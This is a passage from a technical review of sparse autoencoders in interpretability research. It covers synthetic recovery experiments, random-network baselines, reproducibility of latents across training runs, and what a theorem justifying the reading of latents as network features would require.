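The nested pairs show how a latent's meaning can change between datasets. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it is active so often that some ordinary grammar latents are never active without it. On OpenWebText, one of those grammar latents was active 2,129 times, 2,115 of them without the foreign-word latent. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces in prose responds to indentation, and a latent for islands and beaches in prose is active only within that indentation. Labels based on web text would therefore mislead a researcher into thinking the program was about islands.

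A violation means the dictionary is not optimal for the new text. An SAE trained on French or code would have learned different latents from the same network. Training the SAE on a sample of the network's training text would make its data more representative, but the L1 penalty would still favour absorbed and split latents.

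## What have controlled experiments shown?

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers have run experiments in which they know or hold fixed part of the problem, such as the dictionary behind the activations, the network's weights or half of the SAE. SAEs recovered a known dictionary in some of these experiments and missed almost all of it in others. The usual evaluation scores did not reliably distinguish the successes from the failures.

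### Good reconstruction, few features

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) built synthetic activations from 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature was present in one activation out of 32, with a coefficient between 1 and 2. In most settings, some features were paired so that the child appeared only with its parent, as "Labrador" would appear only with "dog". The SAEs had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.

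The full plan has 165 settings, one for every combination of eleven shares of nested pairs, five penalties and three SAE widths. Plascencia ran ten of them, with 20 random starts each. An SAE passed only if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity to that feature of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 SAEs passed. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the median feature's cosine similarity to its closest latent averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. With 256 random latents it would be about 0.34, so training had turned the latents towards the features, but not close to them. In the best-aligned setting, about 115 latents were active at a time, although an activation contained only about six features. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped most, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

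When Plascencia doubled the training steps in the best-aligned setting, the median similarity barely changed, from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then used a faster training method to train another 3,300 SAEs across all 165 settings, and again none recovered the dictionary. A third of these had only 128 latents, too few to recover it. No setting averaged more than 4.6% matched features. All the SAEs shared one random dictionary, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between dictionaries.

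The calculation with dogs and Labradors predicts that an optimal SAE merges a child feature with its parent. Plascencia found no merged latents, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. However, the absence of merges is weaker evidence than the absence of recovery, because the test for a merge was much stricter. A latent of length 1 could lie up to 0.31 from the line of a feature and still match it, but it had to lie within 0.05 of a combination of two features to count as merged.

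### Why a dense code can win

A rough calculation suggests why these SAEs ended up with so many active latents. Without nested pairs, an activation contains eight features on average, and their coefficients add up to about 12. An SAE could instead use 128 latents unrelated to the features, with one pointing in each direction along 64 perpendicular axes. This code reconstructs every activation exactly, and its values add up to about 27.

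At the strongest penalty tested, 0.01, the true code therefore lowers the penalty term by only 0.15. Plascencia's loss also includes half the squared error, which would be about 9.3 for an SAE that always outputs zero. The true dictionary has the lower loss only if the encoder's mistakes add less than 0.15 to the loss, which is about 1.6% of 9.3.

A one-pass encoder that reads along each feature's direction can't be that accurate. When eight features are present, each reading includes some overlap from the other seven, which adds an error of about 7/64, or 11%. The encoder also has to keep absent features off, but with a threshold of 1, the smallest true coefficient, about eight absent features per activation would still turn on.

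By this estimate, the dense code beats the true dictionary at every penalty in the experiment, and the penalty would have to be several times larger for the true dictionary to do better. This can't be the whole explanation, because alignment peaked at a penalty of 0.003 and fell at 0.01. But it means that the experiment provides little evidence about SAEs with much stronger penalties or with a fixed number of active latents.

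### Successes on other synthetic data

Earlier tests were more encouraging. In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data and measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues point out that such tests typically used an expansion factor of about 2, which makes recovery easier than in practice.

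The experiments used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each activation. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct target of 20 active latents. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. One of the three, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each activation. It explained about two thirds of the variance, but it had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

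The data of Korznikov and colleagues are harder than Plascencia's. By the k log(n/k) rule, finding the sparsest code takes about 101 dimensions for their data, which have 100, but about 28 for Plascencia's, which have 64. TopK's success shows that an SAE can learn the right directions even when their codes are barely recoverable. TopK also rules out the dense solution, which would need about 100 active latents here. But BatchTopK does too, at least on average, and it still failed, so recovery seems to depend on details of training that no theorem covers.

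TopK did worse once the features differed in frequency. When Korznikov and colleagues let frequencies range from about 6% to 3 in a million, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance. These results are consistent with the selection rule for the reconstruction loss, under which representing a rare feature reduces the loss only a little.

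They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with correlated features. The average similarity between a true feature and its best latent was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. The other designs averaged between 0.31 and 0.50, although they explained 77–89% of the variance.

The best results come from a much smaller problem. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 sparse features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. The network dropped the ten least important features and kept 22. A TopK SAE with four active latents found all 22 in each of three runs, but with 13 active latents it found 11% of them on average. SAEs with an L1 penalty found 15% at a penalty of 0.003 and 77% at 0.1, which fits the idea that weak penalties contribute to poor recovery.

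| | Plascencia | Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Bal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 64 | 100 | 8 |
| Features | 256 | 3,200 | 32, of which the network kept 22 |
| Features present at a time | about 4 to 8 | 20 | about 1.6 |
| Latents | 128, 256 or 512 | 3,200 | 128 |
| Best result with an L1 penalty | 4.6% of features | not tested | 77% |
| Best result with TopK | not tested | 99.9% | 100% |

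### Untrained networks have dictionary directions too

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, changed the network instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, keeping the trained token vectors in one version and randomising them too in another. They then fitted TopK SAEs to the activations and had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted which tokens activate the latent.

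In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The difference was smaller in larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

A short derivation shows how a random network can give such results. Suppose the data are x = Mz and a layer multiplies them by a random matrix R. The activations are then

Rx = (RM)z

The activations are a sparse combination of fixed directions, the columns of RM, with the same code z as the data. If R has many rows, these directions are nearly as incoherent as the atoms. With m neurons, two perpendicular atoms map to directions with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√m, or 0.04 for 512 neurons. An SAE that can recover M from the data could therefore recover RM from the activations, even though R is untrained.

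A ReLU after the random map weakens this structure but does not eliminate it. A single atom still produces a fixed direction at every positive strength, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. When two atoms are present in equal amounts, the activations in a wide layer have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the sum of the two atoms' separate patterns. The cosine similarity between those two patterns is about 0.32 higher than without the ReLU, because none of their entries is negative.

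In a language model, the atoms at the input are the token vectors, and each position starts with exactly one of them. Random token vectors serve as atoms as well as trained ones do, as long as a token always gets the same vector. A latent that is active on one particular word is then easy to find and explain. In a control, Heap and colleagues removed this fixed dictionary by giving every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the interpretability scores fell to near chance.

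In the same experiments, the latents of random networks responded mostly to one token or a few at every depth, while in trained networks the latents of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. One would expect this if training builds features that the input doesn't contain, although a latent can respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract.

The derivation also applies to the neuron-level theorem. If the threshold b is zero, each neuron in Allen-Zhu and Li's network outputs wᵢ·x, so the untrained layer is a random map. An SAE fitted to it could find a direction for every atom before any neuron has learned an atom. SAE recovery therefore doesn't require neuron-level recovery and isn't evidence of it.

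### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also fitted SAEs to real language models while restricting what the SAE could learn. In one version, the decoder columns kept their random starting directions. In another, each column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random, and training could adjust only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder.

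The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as a text's language, and guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts about it.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
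|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract concludes that the restricted SAEs "match" fully trained ones, but the probing score it quotes comes from the version with a fixed decoder, and the editing score comes from a different version, whose decoder stayed close to its initial values. No single restricted version matches the trained SAE on all three measures in the table. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though each version had only three runs.

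The restricted SAEs are also still partly trained. When the decoder is fixed, training can still freely change the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Probing and interpretability scores depend on those activations. With the decoder kept close to its initial values, latents had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

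A decoder column that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still learn a good deal. It can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, which is about what the median feature had in Plascencia's experiment.

The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing gets about half the points. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, a restricted SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, but still scored 0.485 for editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527, which is barely better than making no edit.

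Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs, and the tables support that reading. Training improves SAEs on most measures, but often by so little that a high score alone is weak evidence that the decoder columns are the network's features.

### Retraining on the same network

If a layer's activations allow only one good dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs trained on that layer should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) partly explain this difference. They found that the latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and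 that these latents cluster in subspaces that reappear from run to run.

A subspace can be stable across SAEs even when its latents are not. For example, one SAE might use the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no column in one has a similarity above 0.71 with a column in the other. If the activations vary in all directions within the plane, neither pair is better, and a researcher should interpret the plane rather than the individual latents.

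Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data makes the latents agree. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both picked the same counterpart and both had a similarity above 0.7 with it. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

| Training activations | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
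|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, and at 25 million it was closer still. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct almost equally well while sharing few latents, as the synthetic experiments would suggest.

Even these shares may overestimate reproducibility. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and two of the three have the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,000 latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights. If they did, some latents may match because they stayed near where they started, and SAEs with different starting weights would agree less.

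The paper also proves that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the data grow. The proof assumes that all optimal SAEs have the same latents, apart from their order, and that training finds an optimum. It therefore can't explain why agreement is incomplete at 50 million activations. The cause could be several equally good dictionaries, imperfect training or too little data.

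Agreement between runs would not show that a latent is correct. An L1 penalty favours the merged column for Labradors over the true one, so every run could learn the same wrong latent.

### From matching directions to causal effects

Because the features in Bal's small network and their directions are known, Bal could also test what the matching latents do. For each of the 22 features that the network kept, Bal set the latent with the most similar direction to zero on inputs that contained only that feature. In the SAE with four active latents, the median effect on the matching output was 134 times the average effect on the other outputs, so most of these latents mainly affected the output that their directions suggested.

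Two of the 22 had no effect, although their similarity to the feature was above 0.999. The network had stored two pairs of features in opposite directions, and Bal ignored the sign when matching. The latent that best matched one feature of a pair therefore pointed in the opposite direction from the other. Since latent values can't be negative, it was active for the first feature but never for the second. Manually setting the latent below zero raised the second feature's output, so the direction could be used to steer that feature even though the latent couldn't detect it.

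This failure may be less serious than it looks. The SAE reconstructed its inputs well, so other latents must have been active when the second feature appeared. One of them might point towards that feature with a slightly lower similarity than the matched latent, and the audit would have missed it. Matching by signed similarity would avoid this problem.

The abstract's much higher failure rate of 77%, for the SAE with 13 active latents, counts 17 of 22 nearest matches. Only one of those 17 reached the 0.90 similarity that the paper requires for recovery. In a repeated run, 18 features met that threshold, and three of their latents were never active.

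Bal then applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using example sentences for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated concept direction, and one of these latents was never active on its concept. More worryingly, a single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either the SAE lacks separate latents for these concepts or their estimated directions share something unrelated to the concepts.

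### Adversarial training and the number of features

The neuron-level theorem makes a prediction about adversarial training, and one group has measured its effects with SAEs. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer uses from each latent's share pᵢ of the total latent activity:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F estimates how many features a layer represents. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. By this measure, a layer is in superposition if F exceeds its number of neurons. On small networks with known features, F had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed from the weights.

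They trained image classifiers against attacks of increasing strength. F rose to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. These results contradict the simple idea that networks are vulnerable because of superposition and become robust by reducing it. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem already gave a reason to doubt that idea, since their network is vulnerable even when the atoms are perpendicular and each has its own neuron.

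Given their theorem, one would expect F to change little on ordinary inputs, because removing the dense mixture barely alters the activations there. Changes of this size suggest that something else happens in these classifiers. These results don't refute the theorem, which covers a two-layer network after ordinary training on data with a known dictionary.

The measurement could also be misleading. Bereska and colleagues used the same L1 penalty of 0.1 for all these SAEs, and this penalty drops isolated features smaller than 0.05. If adversarial training merely halved all activations, features between 0.05 and 0.1 would disappear from the count unless the researchers rescaled the activations first.

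### The direct test

None of these experiments trains a network in the theorem's setting, confirms that its neurons align with the atoms, and then fits an SAE to its activations. Bal's experiment comes closest, but its network reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label. The hidden layer is also linear, so its activations are sparse combinations of fixed directions by construction.

The direct test would be cheap, because it needs only synthetic data and a two-layer network. It could run as follows:

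1. Generate inputs from 1,000 perpendicular atoms, with about 12 present at a time. Let the label depend on only half of the atoms.
2. Train the network with Allen-Zhu and Li's threshold schedule, using 2,000 neurons.
3. Compare each neuron's weights with the atoms. The proof relies on a head start that is too small to matter at this size, so alignment might fail. The test would then already say something about the theorem's reach.
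4. Present each atom alone at several strengths and record the pattern it produces. These patterns are the true activation directions.
5. Fit SAEs from several random starts, and match their decoder columns to the patterns with the sign included.
6. Fit the same SAEs to the untrained network with its threshold at zero.

The atoms that don't affect the label are there to separate learning from mere preservation. A random map keeps every atom. In the trained network, the proof's mechanism gives a neuron no push towards an atom that is unrelated to the label, although the theorem itself assumes that all atoms matter about equally. The two networks should therefore lead to different SAEs:

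| | SAE on the untrained network | SAE on the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that affect the label | a direction for each, spread over all neurons | a direction for each, on a few neurons |
| Atoms that don't | a direction for each, spread over all neurons | no direction |

If the SAE on the trained network found only the atoms that matter, its latents would reflect what training had selected. If it missed many of those atoms even though the neurons aligned with them, then neurons learning the atoms would not be enough for an SAE to recover them, even in the most favourable case.

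A researcher could then set an atom's latents to zero and compare the change in the network's output with the known contribution of that atom's pattern. A later stage could add adversarial training to check whether the SAEs do stay nearly the same.

Even a complete success would apply only to a layer with more neurons than atoms. Repeating the test with 500 neurons, then 100, would be more informative. Once there are too few neurons for each atom to have its own, the network must either drop atoms or let them share neurons. Step 4 would show which happens, and step 5 would show whether an SAE can separate the atoms that share neurons.

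## Which further results would justify reading autoencoder latents as the network's features?

The two-layer test would settle only one small case. To read latents as features in general, researchers would need a theorem that begins with a network's training and ends with how the network uses what each latent represents. Its central statement would be

h = Uc + r

where h is the activation vector, each column of U is the activation direction of one feature, c is the code, and r is the residual that the sparse sum leaves out.

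### A theorem in five parts

The theorem would have to join five results, listed here with what each assumes and concludes.

| Part | Hypothesis | Conclusion | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | sparse data, a prediction loss, fewer neurons than features | h = Uc + r, with incoherent U, sparse c and small r | Allen-Zhu and Li's proof suits wide layers; narrow layers have only hand-built constructions |
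| 2. Statistics | the trained layer and the text it processes | features are rare, and no two appear together too often | measurements contradict this for many features |
| 3. Directions | parts 1 and 2 | a standard SAE learns the columns of U despite r | existing proofs change the training or assume extreme sparsity |
| 4. Codes | decoder columns close to U | the encoder returns nearly the right c | one-pass encoders can fail even with the exact dictionary |
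| 5. Use | accurate codes | later layers compute with c | no theorem |

For the first part, an incoherent U may be unrealistic. Barez and colleagues expect high coherence to be unavoidable in language models, and they describe changing the network as a way around this. Researchers have fine-tuned language models around a fixed SAE until the activations became sparse combinations of its columns, while largely preserving performance. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model and the SAE together and force the columns to be orthogonal. The equation then holds by construction, but for a new network, which helps a developer who deploys that network but not an auditor who has to examine the old one.

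The second part might hold under a weaker condition than the co-occurrence limit in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Dorrell shows that a set of features passes his test for an optimal dictionary, whatever their directions, if each feature still reaches its lowest and highest values while any other is off. Two features can therefore be strongly correlated, as long as each sometimes appears at full strength without the other. Nested pairs such as "Labrador" and "dog" don't meet this condition, because "Labrador" never appears without "dog". Passing the test doesn't show that training finds these features.

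The fifth part needs a better definition before anyone can prove it. If a dictionary reconstructs h exactly, the network's output is a function of the codes even if the columns are arbitrary. A stricter definition would require each neuron in the next layer to depend on only a few entries of c. Suppose a neuron depends only on the first coordinate of h. It then depends on one latent if the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but on both if they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The definition has to use the later layers' weights because two networks with identical activations can use different features. It would be too strict for Allen-Zhu and Li's network, where the output depends on every atom.

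### How a residual leads to a wrong direction

The residual limits how accurately an SAE can recover a direction. Suppose a feature with direction u = (1, 0) and size 1 appears alone, with a residual of length at most 0.3. A decoder column that points exactly along the resulting activation can be up to 17° away from u (a cosine similarity of 0.95).

The SAE also adds reconstruction error. If this error has length 0.2 or less, the column's line is only guaranteed to pass within 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 of u, so the angle between them can reach 30°, a cosine similarity of 0.87.

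Suppose a second feature has the direction v = (0.5, 0.87), 60° from u, and the same error limits. A column along (0.87, 0.5) lies halfway between the two. When the first feature appears, the residual could shift the activation from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.26). The SAE could then reconstruct it as (0.75, 0.43), an error of 0.2. The same can happen in mirror image for the second feature. A single latent then represents both features within the error limits, and its direction doesn't show which one a researcher should name it after.

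Let ε be the sum of the residual and the reconstruction error, divided by the feature's size. In general, two features with cosine similarity ρ can share a latent in this way once ε reaches √((1 − ρ)/2).

| Cosine similarity of the two features | Total error at which one latent can represent both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove that this limit is exact when each activation contains one feature. If ε is below the limit for the closest pair of features, every dictionary that fits the data with one active latent per activation has a separate column for each feature. After rescaling, each column is within ε of its feature.

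When many features are present, the residual can be larger than any one of them. The sum of 20 perpendicular features of size 1 has a length of about 4.5. In the fit by Engels and colleagues for a million latents, 22% of the squared length is unexplained. With that share, the residual here would have a length of about 2.1, roughly twice the size of any feature, and a worst-case bound would not constrain individual directions.

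Averaging over many occurrences of a feature can reduce this error. If the residual points in an unrelated direction each time, its average has a length of about 0.21 over 100 occurrences and about 0.02 over 10,000. But averaging doesn't remove any part of the residual that always accompanies the feature. Real residuals are partly predictable from the activations, so a proof of the third part can't treat them as independent noise.

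### From wrong directions to wrong outputs

Errors in the columns cause errors in the codes. If 20 features of size 1 are present and every column is off by 0.1, even the true code gives a reconstruction that is off by up to 2. If the column errors point in unrelated directions, the reconstruction is off by about 0.45.

Garfinkle and Hillar also bound the errors in the code. In this example, with perpendicular features, their bound on the sum of the coefficient errors is more than 34, whatever the constants are. The coefficients add up to 20, so a code of all zeros would satisfy the bound. Actual codes may be much more accurate, but the fifth part needs a guarantee that they are.

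A Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the output without using the codes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If the later layers have Lipschitz constant K, replacing h with a reconstruction ĥ changes the output by at most K‖h − ĥ‖.

K is usually bounded for a deep network by multiplying the bounds for its layers. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a million. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained to keep this bound below 10, predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of a standard baseline required raising the bound to 10^264. With that bound, guaranteeing an output change of less than 1 would require a reconstruction error below 10^−264.

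The true sensitivity is probably far lower, because the bound assumes that every layer amplifies the same error as much as it can. A useful theorem would bound the effect of the errors SAEs make on the activations that occur in practice. This would be easier to prove for networks that correct small errors, as in the constructions by Hänni and colleagues. But even a perfect bound on output changes wouldn't establish the fifth part, because arbitrary columns can satisfy such a bound too.

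### What noise-tolerant dictionary learning could supply

Classical results come closest to the third part. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) study noisy, sparse combinations of atoms from a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. Their loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, using the best code for each example. They prove that, with enough data, this loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary.

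In their result, noise limits accuracy when the atoms overlap, because the penalty must be large enough for the noise level and the error bound grows with the penalty. Perpendicular atoms avoid this limit, so more data can make the error as small as desired. The result also holds with outliers unrelated to the dictionary, provided their total squared length is small enough.

Several assumptions prevent its use for SAEs:

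- Products of two nonzero coefficients must average zero. SAE codes are never negative, so these products are always positive.
- The noise must be equally strong in all directions and uncorrelated with the code. A dense component in every activation is neither noise of this kind nor a small set of outliers.
- All sets of k atoms must be equally likely, which rules out rare features and nested ones.

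The constants also make one condition impossible to meet for 16,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, even if each example contains a single atom, because a ratio that can't exceed 1 would have to be greater than 12. With 16 times as many atoms as dimensions, the condition can hold only above about 165,000 dimensions. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that the limit on the number of atoms comes from their proof technique, so a better proof might remove it. They also don't show that any algorithm reaches the minimum near the true dictionary.

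Garfinkle and Hillar assume nothing about the noise except that its length is bounded, so their theorem covers structured residuals. Their conclusion is also stronger, because it applies to every sufficiently sparse dictionary that fits the data, not just to one local minimum. The true atoms must appear in enough different combinations, but the combinations need not be equally common.

They require a lot of data. For 16,000 features that appear three at a time, their simplest formula gives about 2 × 10^16 activations, whereas Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. Simulations on small cases suggest that a small fraction of the formula's number is enough.

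A more serious limit is that the guarantee weakens as the SAE gets wider. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the theorem relies on combinations in which each feature appears three times. It guarantees recovery of all 1,000 features with 1,000 latents, 800 with 1,100 latents, and none with 1,500. Whenever activations contain more than one feature, the theorem guarantees no recovery once there are twice as many latents as features. Researchers don't know how many features a layer has, so they can't tell whether their SAE is narrow enough.

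These results could still provide much of the third part, but they don't prove that SAE training, with its one-pass encoder, finds a dictionary that fits closely enough. Guarantees for individual features would also help. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem can already guarantee some columns even when it can't guarantee all of them. A result of this kind could cover large, frequent features that aren't nested in others, even if it didn't cover the rest.

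### The theorem has to fail for an untrained network

A proof of all five parts would not show what training had achieved if the same statement were also true of a network with random weights. This can easily happen, because a random linear layer already satisfies h = Uc + r, with no residual, on noiseless sparse data. Whether the second, third and fourth parts hold then depends on the data and the SAE, not on training.

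An untrained network can also pass a causal test. If the output layer is random and linear too, each atom contributes separately to the output. Setting an atom's latent to zero then removes exactly that atom's contribution, as it would in a network that had learned to use the atom.

The theorem should therefore include a quantity that training changes. One candidate is the length of the columns of U. In a random layer with 512 neurons, all atoms produce columns of about the same length, typically differing by 3%. If training selects atoms, the columns for those that matter to the task should become much longer than the others. For features computed from several atoms, the theorem would need to show more than readability, because wide random layers already make conjunctions readable.

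### What researchers can check in a single model

Without the general theorem, researchers can look for evidence about one network and one SAE. They can check whether the dictionary and codes an SAE has found meet the conditions of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem. If they do, every other dictionary that fits equally well with the same size and sparsity must be nearly the same. The conditions are computable, but checking them is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

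*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a check that takes less computation. It tests whether decoding a sparse code leaves its length nearly unchanged. Testing every combination of 40 active latents out of 4,096 would involve about 10^96 cases, so the check covers only combinations that occur in the data. For each pair of inputs, it tests the set of all latents active on either one.

The paper proves that two SAEs passing this check have nearly the same dictionary and codes, provided that both reconstruct the data well and that latents combine in enough different ways. The difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. On Pythia-160M, the squared errors were still between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations of length 1, so we can't conclude much from this limit about the SAEs in the experiment.

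A certificate can also confirm the wrong dictionary. In the example with dogs and Labradors, the absorbed dictionary fits every activation with one active latent. By Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, any other two-column dictionary that fits them with one active latent must match the absorbed dictionary, so the certificate would confirm it. The true dictionary doesn't count as a rival solution, because it needs two active latents for a Labrador.

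Another option is to compare several training runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, match the columns of two SAEs and average the similarity of the matched pairs. For TopK SAEs on language-model activations, the average reached 0.80. This is compatible with reports that fewer than half of the features reappear after retraining, because half of the pairs could have a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6.

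*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* also compares the codes from repeated runs. It reports the following results for SAEs with 40 active latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. The last column converts the paper's overlap measure into a number of latents.

| SAE | Average similarity of matched columns | Active latents shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | about 23 of 40 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.87 | about 31 of 40 |
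| The same, with a penalty for overlapping columns and a five-step encoder | 0.80 | about 22 of 40 |

On synthetic data with random directions, the version in the last row was almost perfectly consistent, with a column similarity of 0.999. That consistency didn't carry over to Pythia, a real network, where the same version had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest consistency. The paper attributes this to optimisation rather than to the encoder's design.

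Causal tests provide evidence that certificates and repeated runs cannot. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a feature removes the behaviour associated with it, whether activating the feature alone produces that behaviour, and whether the effects are limited to the concept in the label. A latent that passes all three tests is useful for controlling the model, whether or not its column belongs to a true dictionary.

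A more demanding test replaces large parts of the network at once. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the outputs of all feed-forward blocks in an 18-layer transformer with reconstructions from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the prompts. This suggests that the latents represent a good part of what these blocks compute, but the errors are too large to treat the replacement as the same network.

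### Is a true dictionary necessary?

Researchers disagree about which of these results to pursue first. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls identifiability a "bare minimum" for some applications. If two SAEs trained on the same layer imply different mechanisms, they can't both be right about how the network works. Song and colleagues add that researchers can't build on earlier findings if each new SAE has different features. They also report that more consistent SAEs recover the true features better on synthetic data, where those features are known.

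Two different dictionaries don't always conflict, since they may describe the same plane with different pairs of columns. Consistency across training runs also doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, as long as their variances differ, yet few researchers would call those directions the network's features. Consistency checks are most useful for finding doubtful latents. If a latent disappears on retraining, a researcher needs other evidence before attributing it to the network.

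Some researchers want to replace or extend the current approach. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that a network's features exist at several levels of detail. A wider SAE may split a "scientist" feature into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, but the researcher chooses the width, and it may not match the distinctions the network has learned. They propose using methods from physics that describe a system at a chosen scale and bound how much the omitted detail can affect the result. These methods would directly address the residual, which most SAE theorems ignore. Dorrell's finding that optimal dictionaries split hierarchies also supports a change of method.

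Greenspan and colleagues have so far offered a research agenda and not a bound for a trained language model. They also don't expect to find a single correct scale. If several scales are equally valid, no method can return a single correct set of features for the network, and the five-part theorem would have to specify the level of detail at which U describes the layer.

Others judge SAEs by what people can do with them. On this view, a latent that detects a concept on new text or changes a behaviour as intended is useful, whether or not its direction is true. The Pythia-160M experiments give some support for treating usefulness and truth as separate questions. Allowing negative latent values made the SAEs more consistent but lowered their score for removing spurious correlations from 0.38 to 0.33. Accuracy in detecting known concepts barely changed, at about 0.91. These results come from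 one small model, and the removal test may favour ordinary TopK SAEs because it sets latents to zero.

This position works well for known concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that supervised methods, which learn a direction from labelled examples, may be more reliable than SAEs for those. The main attraction of an SAE is that it might find something nobody thought to look for, and tests on known concepts can't show how much it has missed.
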